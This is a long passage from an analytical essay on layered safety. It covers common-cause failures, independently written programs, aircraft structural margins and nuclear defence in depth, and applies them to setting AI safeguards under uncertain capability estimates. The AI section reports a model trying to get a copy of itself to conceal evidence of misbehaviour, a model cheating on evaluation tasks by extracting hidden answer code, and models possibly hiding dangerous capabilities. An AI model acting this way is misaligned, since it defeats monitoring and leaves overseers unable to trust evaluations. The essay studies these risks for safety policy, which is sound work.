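An analyst who knows nothing about *c* can still set an upper limit on the chance that all the layers fail. That chance cannot exceed the smallest single *p*, because the most reliable layer would have to fail too.

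The smallest *p* among the vessel's alarm, shutdown and relief valve is 0.01, so if control fails every ten years, the vessel bursts at most once in 1,000 years on average. If the layers are independent, it bursts once in a million years. Knowing only the three values of *p* leaves the burst rate uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and each added layer widens the range. Dung and Mai's two figures for ten AI safety techniques are the ends of the same kind of range.

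Layers can sometimes protect better than they would if they failed independently. Rausand gives the example of two machines that expose each other to heat or vibration. While one is out of service, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. But he says risk analysts usually have to deal with the opposite kind of dependence, where one failure makes another more likely.

The limit is most useful when one layer is very reliable. If one of the vessel's layers had a *p* of 0.0001, the vessel would meet its target however the layers' failures were linked. But the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and few sites could run enough tests to show that a layer is that good.

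### Programs written independently

Rust and weather do not cause software faults, so software can be used to study joint failures that have no physical cause. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, in the hope that working separately will lead them to make different mistakes. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

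In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared its results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million tests.

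Most of the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests in which two or more failed. There were 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much more closely linked than that average suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 of the million tests, and one of the California programs failed all 323 of those tests but only 936 in total. If their failures had been independent, we would expect them to fail together less than once. Their joint failure rate equalled the smaller of their two individual rates, which is the upper limit.

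The programmers had made similar mistakes, and about half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected in an earlier experiment.

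Despite this result, using several versions can still greatly reduce failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that a vote among three of the programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

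In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The study with 82 faults had not tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults could not show this either, because in their own experiment seemingly unrelated faults had made different programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

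Their best evidence was *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA experiment with 20 programs that one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. A more rigorous process may still reduce joint failures, as Avizienis believed, but Knight and Leveson were right to ask for a controlled experiment before anyone relied on that process.

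The critics had a better argument about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if most of the programs make similar errors. Otherwise they disagree, and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. This is true of a missile interceptor, but not of every system. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed, so only errors that led both programs to the same wrong answer were dangerous.

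The experiment has become relevant again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started trying this. Versions written by the same model may well share more faults than programs written by 27 students.

### Demands that are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains such results without any contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two people write programs separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

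P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the programmers have no contact with each other.

The same reasoning applies to physical layers. Suppose 1 in 100 pressure rises is so fast that the shutdown and the relief valve each fail half the time. In the other rises, each fails 5 times in 1,000. Overall, each layer has a *p* of about 0.01. But the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000025 = 0.0025, which is 25 times what the product rule gives. Almost all the joint failures occur in the fast rises.

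The same formula applies to an unknown *p* shared by two layers, but here the spread comes from variability, not error. An analyst who tests the layers only on slow rises can miss this variability. Each layer would then seem about twice as reliable as it is, and joint failures would seem a hundred times rarer than they are.

A majority vote can even make failure more likely on hard inputs. If nine out of ten programmers would get an input wrong, a single program has a 90 per cent chance of failing on it, but a vote among three has a 97 per cent chance. Several versions are therefore better than one only if there are not too many such inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee derived a condition for this.

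Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own θ for every input, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if both layers tend to be more likely to fail in the same incidents, and negative if one tends to be more reliable in incidents where the other is less so. Suppose the vessel's shutdown is more likely to fail only when pressure rises fast, and the relief valve only when the gas is sticky. The two conditions are equally rare and never occur in the same incident. Each layer still has a *p* of about 0.01, but both fail in only 0.000075 of incidents, less often than if they were independent.

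In this model, designers should look for layers with different weaknesses, even if that means choosing a second layer with a worse *p*, which may be the better choice. The same applies to AI safeguards, where one disguised request may be hard for every filter to catch.

The model is difficult to use for more than this kind of guidance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual, because engineers can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. They add that it remains hard to say how reliable any particular system is.

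### Where values of *c* come from

The analyst could in principle estimate *c* by counting how many of the shutdown's failures coincide with failures of the relief valve, but the shutdown fails too rarely for this to be practical. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *c* is below 0.092, she would need about 32 shutdown failures, none shared with the valve. Because the shutdown fails only once in 100 demands, that would take about 3,200 demands, or some 270 years of monthly tests.

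Sites can pool their records, as nuclear operators in several countries do through an international database, but the analyst then has to ask again whether other sites' records apply to hers. Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, says that a lack of data makes the parameters of all the standard common-cause models hard to estimate. She had to rely on expert judgement to build a more detailed model for the emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants.

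Most engineers therefore use a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, staff training and control of the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of *c*. According to Rausand, this value is between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and valves, and between 0.005 and 0.05 for the computers that connect them.

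If the vessel's *c* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, its burst frequency could be from 2.0 to 10.8 per million years, so the checklist score could determine whether the vessel meets its target. The standard's range is also for components of a safety system, whereas a relief valve works quite differently from an electronic shutdown. Their true *c* may be below 0.01 if they have little in common, or above 0.1 if the site maintains both badly.

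Some systems need a far lower failure rate than any of these figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this for a pair of programs would take three billion hours of testing without a joint failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. They think the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

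### Lowering *c*

The checklists also list remedies, each for a particular similarity between layers. Separate rooms protect against fire and flood, different designs against a flaw in one model, and different maintenance staff against repeated mistakes. The method used in the British nuclear industry has eight factors, including safety culture and how well engineers understand the system.

Adding up points for these factors can be misleading, because the benefit of one remedy may depend on another. Putting two sensors in separate rooms does little good if the same technician sets both from the same faulty manual. Zitrou designed her model partly to include such interactions.

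Frequent testing can also help, because a common cause does not always disable every layer at once. In another of Rausand's examples, damp air gradually damages the gas detectors in a room, and a long time may pass between one failure and the next. If the site tests one detector every month instead of all of them once a year, it is more likely to find the problem while some detectors still work.

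When engineers remove a common cause, they also need to lower *p* in their calculation. Rausand warns that they often forget this. Suppose half of each layer's failures come from common causes, *p* is 0.01, and the site eliminates all of those causes. Each layer's *p* then falls to 0.005, and both layers fail together 25 times in a million demands. An analyst who changes *c* to zero but leaves *p* at 0.01 gets 100 times in a million, which is four times too high.

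## Choosing between a larger margin, another layer, a test and better data

Removing common causes costs money that a company could instead spend on making each part stronger, adding another layer, testing the design, or collecting better data for the calculation. Erdem Acar, Raphael Haftka and their colleagues compared these options for aircraft in a series of studies that began at the University of Florida.

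### Six measures for one piece of aircraft

*Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka, 2007) models a small piece of aircraft structure and six ways to make it safer. Three help the structure tolerate uncertainty: the safety factor of 1.5, a deliberately low value for the strength of the material, and a second part that can take over if the first breaks. The other three reduce the uncertainty itself, through a certification test, smaller errors in the calculations, or less variability between aircraft.

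The low material value is usually the *B-basis* value, the strength that 90 per cent of pieces exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers estimate it by breaking small samples. If strength has a standard deviation of 8 per cent and they test 50 samples, the B-basis value is about 87 per cent of the average strength. A designer who uses it instead of the average adds about 15 per cent to the material, on top of the factor of 1.5.

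In *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Haftka and Kim give the inputs for a later version of the model, which leaves out the second part. A company may misjudge the load by up to 10 per cent and be wrong by up to 10 per cent at each of two steps in predicting the strength. It may also build the part up to 3 per cent too thick or too thin. The model again treats every value within these limits as equally likely. Among aircraft of one type, the load has a standard deviation of 10 per cent and the strength one of 8 per cent. A two-level calculation draws the errors once for each imaginary company and the variability separately for each aircraft.

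Acar, Kale and Haftka used a model of this kind in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*. They found that the safety factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Airliners are far safer than that. Adding conservative material values and a certification test lowered the calculated probability to about 1 in 10 million. The paper suggests that cautious load estimates and redundant parts may explain why real aircraft are safer still.

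### Where the ranking comes from

In the 2007 comparison, reducing variability improved safety the most, followed by reducing errors, a certification test, and an extra safety factor. Acar adds in his dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, that even a small reduction in errors improves safety more than a certification test does.

We can partly reproduce this ranking with the inputs above and the lognormal formula for β, leaving out the test and the second part:

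| Design | Failures per 100,000 parts |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 alone | 660 |
| Factor of 1.5 and B-basis strength | 42 |
| The same, with 10% more material | 4.5 |
| The same, with every error halved | 3.9 |
| The same, with all variability halved | 0.3 |

These failure rates are higher than those of real aircraft, partly because Acar, Haftka and Kim assume that every aircraft encounters the worst load its designers expect. Halving the variability helps more than halving the errors because variability accounts for more of the total scatter with these inputs.

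The ranking also depends on how far a company can take each measure. Halving every error reduces failures about as much as adding 10 per cent more material, so adding 20 per cent would do better. A factory also cannot halve the variability of gusts, and halving only the scatter in the material reduces failures from 42 to 11 per 100,000.

Even that benefit can disappear if the designer makes the part thinner. With less scatter, the B-basis value rises from 87 to 93 per cent of the average strength, which allows a part 7 per cent thinner. Acar and colleagues recommend raising the B-basis value when variability falls, but in this rough calculation, a designer who did so and thinned the part to match would get 67 failures per 100,000, more than before the factory improved its quality control. The company has to decide how to divide the improvement between safety and saving weight.

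### What a test reveals

In the 2007 comparison, certification tests were effective when errors were large, and redundancy was more effective when errors were small.

Suppose two companies make panels that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in service. The first company's only risk is a 1 in 500 chance that its strength calculation is wrong, in which case half of its panels will fail. The second company's calculation is certainly right, but 1 panel in 1,000 is weak because of a flaw in the metal.

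Each company can either add a second panel that can carry the load alone, or test one panel under a load heavier than any it will carry in service. We assume that the test breaks 95 per cent of panels designed from a wrong calculation, and that the company then corrects the design.

| Cause of failure | Neither measure | Second panel | Test of one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
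| Flaws in individual panels | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A second panel does little for the first company because its design relies on the same wrong calculation. A test works well there because breaking one panel reveals a problem that affects all of them. At the second company, the tested panel is almost certainly sound, but that doesn't show whether the next one has a flaw. A second panel helps there because two flawed panels rarely end up side by side.

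A certification test also misses some errors that all copies of a part share. In the model, the company tests the part at 1.5 times the load it has calculated. If it has underestimated the load, it builds a part that is too weak and then tests it at too low a load. Measuring loads in flight could reveal the mistake, but testing more parts at the same load could not.

The test is less informative if the design already has a large margin. Acar and colleagues found that tests are most effective when safety factors are low. In the rough calculation, the average part can bear 1.73 times the expected load once the designer has used the B-basis value. It would still pass a test at 1.5 times that load if the true average strength were 13 per cent lower than calculated. This is probably one reason why a single pass improves safety less than a better calculation does.

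US rules already let designers use a smaller margin when a structure has a backup. According to *Increasing Allowable Flight Loads by Improved Structural Modeling* (Acar, Haftka and colleagues, 2006), designers use the B-basis strength value, which 90 per cent of pieces exceed, if a structure has several ways to carry the load. If it has only one, they use the stricter A-basis value, which 99 per cent exceed. With a standard deviation of 8 per cent and unlimited samples, a single part needs about 10 per cent more material than a part with a backup.

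The two rules match quite well if the parts' strengths vary independently. One part in 10 is weaker than the B-basis value, so two parts are both weaker 1 time in 100, which is also how often a single part is weaker than the A-basis value. But if the two parts share an error in the calculated strength, replacing the larger margin with a second part leaves the structure less safe than the rule implies.

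### Paying once or paying on every aircraft

A stronger part or a second part adds weight to every aircraft, while a company pays for a test or a better model only once, however many aircraft it builds.

*Being Conservative with a Limited Number of Structural Tests* (Park, Kim and Haftka, 2011) calculates how much weight tests of structural elements save if the failure probability stays the same. These elements are larger than material samples but smaller than a wing. A design based on no element tests is 3.7 per cent heavier than one based on three. Going from three tests to five saves another 1.3 per cent.

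Each additional test saves less, but even the smaller saving may be worthwhile for a large fleet. Acar, Haftka and colleagues assume 100 types of element and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in *Reliability-Based Structural Design of Aircraft Together with Future Tests*. Two more tests of each element would mean 200 more tests, and all 1,000 aircraft could be lighter. The same 200 tests would be much harder to justify for a single spacecraft.

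Testing more material samples also saves weight, because the B-basis value is set lower when there are few samples. With a standard deviation of 8 per cent, going from 30 samples to 300 raises the B-basis value from about 86 to 89 per cent of the average strength. The designer can then use about 3 per cent less material.

Acar found in his dissertation that a designer should reduce the strength by *more* when the tested pieces are stronger than predicted. A good result from a few pieces may only mean that those pieces happened to be strong.

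A better model can replace some tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration explains in *Proof of Structure* (2014) that manufacturers must test structures unless they have shown their analysis to be reliable.

The 2006 study shows how a better model can reduce uncertainty. It concerns sandwich panels, which have thin outer sheets bonded to a honeycomb core. Engineers had described the toughness of the bond with one average value, although test results ranged from 443 to 1,047 newtons per metre. Much of this scatter was error from ignoring how toughness depends on the mix of pulling and sliding forces at the crack. A model that included this mix reduced the standard deviation from 162 to 114 newtons per metre.

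Acar and colleagues compare this to measuring gravity in several cities. Someone who believes gravity is the same everywhere will attribute all the differences to scatter, although altitude explains some of them.

With the better model, the panels could carry 13.1 per cent more load and were a fifth as likely to fail. If the designers kept the original failure probability instead, the panels could carry 26.5 per cent more. However, the B-basis toughness of one design fell from 309 to 267 because the old average had overestimated it.

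Reducing error and variability together can save more weight than the sum of the two separate savings. *Effects of Uncertainty Reduction on Weight of Composite Laminates at Cryogenic Temperatures* reports that, for layered composites at very low temperatures, accounting for chemical shrinkage in the analysis saved 12 per cent of the weight, quality control saved 20 per cent, and both together saved 37 per cent. This is probably because the designer still needs most of the margin while one source of uncertainty remains large.

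### Why a safer design has a less certain failure probability

The 2007 comparison also found that as engineers add safety measures, the failure probability falls but becomes more uncertain. This presumably refers to relative uncertainty, since the absolute range narrows.

The rough calculation shows the same effect. Suppose one company's parts are 10 per cent weaker than it believes, and another's are 10 per cent stronger. If both use only the factor of 1.5, the probability of failure is about 1 in 100 for the first company's parts and about 1 in 20,000 for the second's, a ratio of 200. If both also use B-basis values, the probabilities are about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 10 million, a ratio of 1,000.

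The error is the same size in both cases, but failures are now further out in the tail, where the same shift in strength changes the probability by a larger factor. A company that has done everything right therefore has a very low failure probability that it cannot state precisely. This makes it hard to prove that a design meets a strict target, but it doesn't justify leaving out a safety measure. Even the worse company's parts fail about 30 times less often with B-basis values than without them.

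### The costs of another layer

A ship with four engines can be more likely to lose all power than a ship with one very reliable engine, because a single cause can stop all four. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) therefore goes too far in saying that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into that one. Suppose each of the four engines fails on 5 voyages in 100, and 1 per cent of those failures, perhaps from dirty fuel, stop all four. The ship then loses all power on about 5 voyages in 10,000. A single engine that failed on 1 voyage in 10,000 would be safer, if anyone could build one. The paper does add that using different types of engine would reduce the risk further.

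Four engines also need more repair work than one. At least one of the four fails on about 19 voyages in 100, compared with 5 in 100 for a ship with a single such engine. Each repair is another chance to make a mistake, and the pipes and controls that connect the engines can also fail.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose each pressure sensor on the steel vessel misses 1 in 100 dangerous rises and gives a false signal once in ten years. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, either of two sensors can shut the vessel down. In a *two-out-of-three* arrangement, two of three must agree. Assume that staff notice a false signal and repair the sensor within a day.

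| Arrangement | Missed rises per 10,000 | False shutdowns per 100 years | Missed rises, if 10% of failures are shared | False shutdowns, if 10% of false signals are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 | 0.02 | 12 | 1 |

If the sensors fail independently, two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many dangerous rises as one-out-of-two. But if the sensors share 10 per cent of their failures, the two arrangements miss almost the same number, because shared failures then cause most of the misses. Two-out-of-three voting requires a third sensor, but it still prevents about 95 per cent of the false shutdowns.

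The advantage depends on quick repairs. If nobody noticed a false signal for a year, a second sensor would often fail in the meantime, causing a false shutdown about once in 20 years even if the sensors had no shared causes of failure.

False alarms can also make people less reliable. In the fault tree example, the sensor caused only 5 of the alarm's roughly 100 failures in 1,000 demands. A second sensor that could also trigger the alarm would prevent almost all of those 5 failures, but it would double the false alarms. If the extra false alarms led the operator to ignore one more of every 200 real alarms, they would cancel the benefit.

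People may also take less care if they know there is a backup, as Hansson's drivers did with better brakes. Suppose one operator checks a tank level and misses one error in ten. The site adds a second operator who checks independently, and both become less careful because each relies on the other. The pair still misses fewer errors than the original operator did alone, unless each misses more than about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1.

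Relying on a backup can be much more dangerous if doing so makes the site need it more often. The automatic trip on Chambers's petrol tank was a backup for an error he expected 0.25 times a year. If the operators got used to letting the trip end every filling, the site would need it 50 times a year, and with a *p* of 0.1 the trip would fail five times a year.

### Layers that the calculation does not require

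Another layer therefore has drawbacks, and its calculated benefit may be small. American nuclear regulators have long disagreed about whether to require such layers anyway.

In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". People had used such appeals to resist changes that risk calculations supported. For example, these appeals had delayed new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes, because the tubes were one of the barriers. But the committee accepted that extra layers could compensate for weaknesses in the calculations.

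A paper attached to the letter, by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, describes two views. *Structuralists* keep asking what would happen if a given barrier failed, and add another in case it does. They want a balance between preventing accidents and limiting the damage, so they require a reactor to have a containment building and an emergency plan however unlikely an accident seems. *Rationalists* set numerical targets, calculate whether the plant meets them, and then add layers to compensate for what the calculation leaves uncertain.

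Sorensen and colleagues think the structuralist approach has kept reactors safe but has also imposed some unnecessary requirements. Engineers using it missed some serious accident sequences until they began to calculate risk for the whole plant. The rationalist approach avoids unnecessary layers, but it could remove more layers than many people would accept. The committee notes that a plant might conceivably meet its target for large early releases of radioactivity without containment. Such a plant would have no containment to limit a release if core damage were more likely than calculated.

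A regulator can't use either approach to decide when a plant has enough layers. The committee proposed limiting the uncertainty of the calculated risk as well as the risk itself. Its example was a reactor with core damage once in 10,000 years and a containment that fails in half of those accidents. That level of protection had generally been enough to meet the safety goal for early deaths. But if the uncertainty about large releases exceeded the limit, the designers would have to improve the containment or make such releases less likely.

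The same rule would change the decision about the steel vessel with the doubtful industry records. Its mean of 8.3 bursts in a million years met the target of 10, but there was a 10 per cent chance that the true frequency was 83. If the regulator allowed only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the target, the vessel would not meet the rule. The site could add an independent layer with a *p* of 0.1, which would reduce the frequency of 83 to 8.3, or pay for an audit to find out whether the records apply. There is a 90 per cent chance that a reliable audit would show that the vessel needs no further layer.

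Such a limit covers only the uncertainty in the calculation. The committee admitted that setting it would take considerable judgement, especially for anything left out of the calculation. Fire models in 1999 did not cover smoke, for example, so the committee would require barriers to stop smoke from spreading. It also wanted strict controls and regular inspections wherever one fire could damage the cables of redundant systems, because estimates of how often such fires occur were highly subjective.

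Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise for the regulations as a whole. The NRC would keep the structuralist view for the main lines of defence, such as preventing core damage and containing its effects, and use the rationalist view for the details below them. They called this compromise pragmatic, and expected the rationalist view to provide the better theoretical basis once risk models covered most of what matters.

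The compromise also makes sense because a required containment protects against accidents nobody has listed, while a third identical pump mostly protects against failures engineers can already estimate. The argument for ignoring the calculation is therefore much stronger for the containment than for the pump.

### Matching the measure to the uncertainty

Engineers can choose more easily among the measures if they first ask what they do not know:

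| What is uncertain | What helps most | What helps less |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the strength calculation is right | A test, or a better model | A second part from the same calculation |
| Whether the load calculation is right | Measuring loads in service, or a larger margin | A test at the calculated load |
| Which individual parts are weak | Quality control, or a second part | Testing one part |
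| The average and scatter of a material | More samples, with a low design value until then | A second part made of the same material |
| When an extreme load will come | A larger margin, or a layer that does not carry the load | An identical part under the same load |
| Whether data from other sites apply | An audit or local records | Another layer with a credit from the same data |
| Which dangers are missing from the list | A different kind of layer, whatever the calculation shows | More precise values for the listed dangers |

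## Setting AI safeguards when the capability estimate is uncertain

The safeguards an AI model needs depend on what the model can do, which developers can only estimate. They face a choice similar to that of an engineer who doubts her load calculation and can measure the load in service or build in a larger margin.

### Capability as load

In engineering terms, a model's capability is the load and its safeguards provide the strength. A model that can break into a power company's network needs stronger filters, monitors and access rules than one that can't. A capability threshold works like a building code, since it specifies which layers the developer needs for a given load.

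*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' published thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model can reach "High" by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

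The comparison with engineering is imperfect because nobody has a common unit for a model's hacking skill and a filter's strength. A bracket's load and strength are both in kilograms, so an engineer can subtract one from the other and calculate a reliability index. An AI developer instead compares the capability estimate with the threshold, and has to trust that the layers required above the threshold are strong enough.

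AI capability also grows, whereas the worst gust an airliner will meet does not double while the airliner is in service. A trained model changes little, although better tools or further training can make it more capable. Its successor, however, may be much more capable and need stronger safeguards.

Tests may also miss some of what a model can do. If a model fails a test, the developer learns only that it did not succeed with those tools and instructions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a model might also deliberately hide a dangerous capability.

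Finally, greater capability (the load) may weaken the safeguards (the strength). In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, described incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A more capable model might succeed, and the monitoring would then fail when the developer most needed it.

### Measuring capability in hours

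A widely used capability estimate is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of their successful attempts. The AI model then tries each task six times. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, and the model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

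In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

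| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard method counts a cheat as a failure, which assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

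METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

### A threshold of 32 hours

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon at or above a hypothetical threshold of 32 hours. The policy also requires a margin of two, so the developer may use the weaker safeguards only if the estimated horizon is at most half the threshold, or 16 hours. Mythos Preview's estimate is 16 hours, so it would just qualify for the weaker safeguards.

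To find the chance that such a model is already over the threshold, we can fit a lognormal distribution to the width of the interval. A 95 per cent interval covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln(55/8.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.476

If the distribution is centred on 16 hours, the threshold is ln(2)/0.476 = 1.46 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of being over it is 7 per cent. But even on a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the interval is √(8.5 × 55), or about 22 hours, and a distribution centred there gives a 21 per cent chance. Since the estimate was "at least" 16 hours, the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

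The margin also shrinks with each new model. If horizons double every four months, a margin of two lasts four months. The table gives the chance that a model on this trend is over the threshold, assuming that the uncertainty stays the same:

| Time after the first model | Centred on 16 hours at the start | Centred on 22 hours at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7% | 21% |
| 2 months | 23% | 46% |
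| 4 months | 50% | 74% |

A margin of *m* lasts 4 × log₂(*m*) months. To cover the whole interval for Mythos Preview, the developer would need a margin of 55/16, or about 3.4, which would last about seven months. METR's measurement usually takes up at least one or two weeks of that time.

Real models may already have passed the 32-hour threshold. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and OpenAI began releasing Astra about four months after the estimate for Mythos Preview appeared. Faisal's account is second-hand and "about a working week" is vague, but 40 hours would exceed that threshold.

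For GPT-5.6 Sol, how the developer scores cheating matters more than the margin. The same method gives about a 1 in 40 chance that the model's time horizon is over 32 hours if attempts that involve cheating count as failures, and about a 2 in 3 chance if the developer discards them.

### Errors outside the interval

The published intervals also omit some sources of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that the original analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. But some tasks have only a few human attempts, and for tasks at which no human succeeded, the time is a guess.

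If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. An estimate of 16 hours could then mean 7 or 37 hours, and that error alone is larger than a margin of two. Including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

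The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every variation of this reanalysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels when we divide one horizon by another. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a new model is twice as capable as the last one on these tasks, while being unsure whether either model's horizon is over 32 hours.

A factor of two in task length may not be the same step in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of two could therefore give plenty of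 warning at one length and very little at another.

The 50 per cent level is also an odd choice for a safety threshold, since an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. How much retrying helps depends on why the model fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the last group.

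Some researchers think the estimates overstate how well models do real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks whose answers a computer can check. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capability index.

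If benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice, a threshold based on them already includes a hidden safety margin, like the cautious wind models in building codes. But the size of that margin probably depends on the danger. Writing a good research report takes judgement that benchmarks measure badly, whereas an attacker can easily check whether a program breaks into a computer. Poor results on office work are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release without cyber safeguards.

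Better tests would reduce some of these errors, but the models keep changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Buffers in safety frameworks

Developers set out their thresholds in *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on severe risks, and some of these have included a fixed buffer. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, planned tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that narrowly passed one test should still be safe at the next.

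That buffer is measured in compute, so it protects against a dangerous capability only if capability rises smoothly enough with compute for the tests to give warning. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

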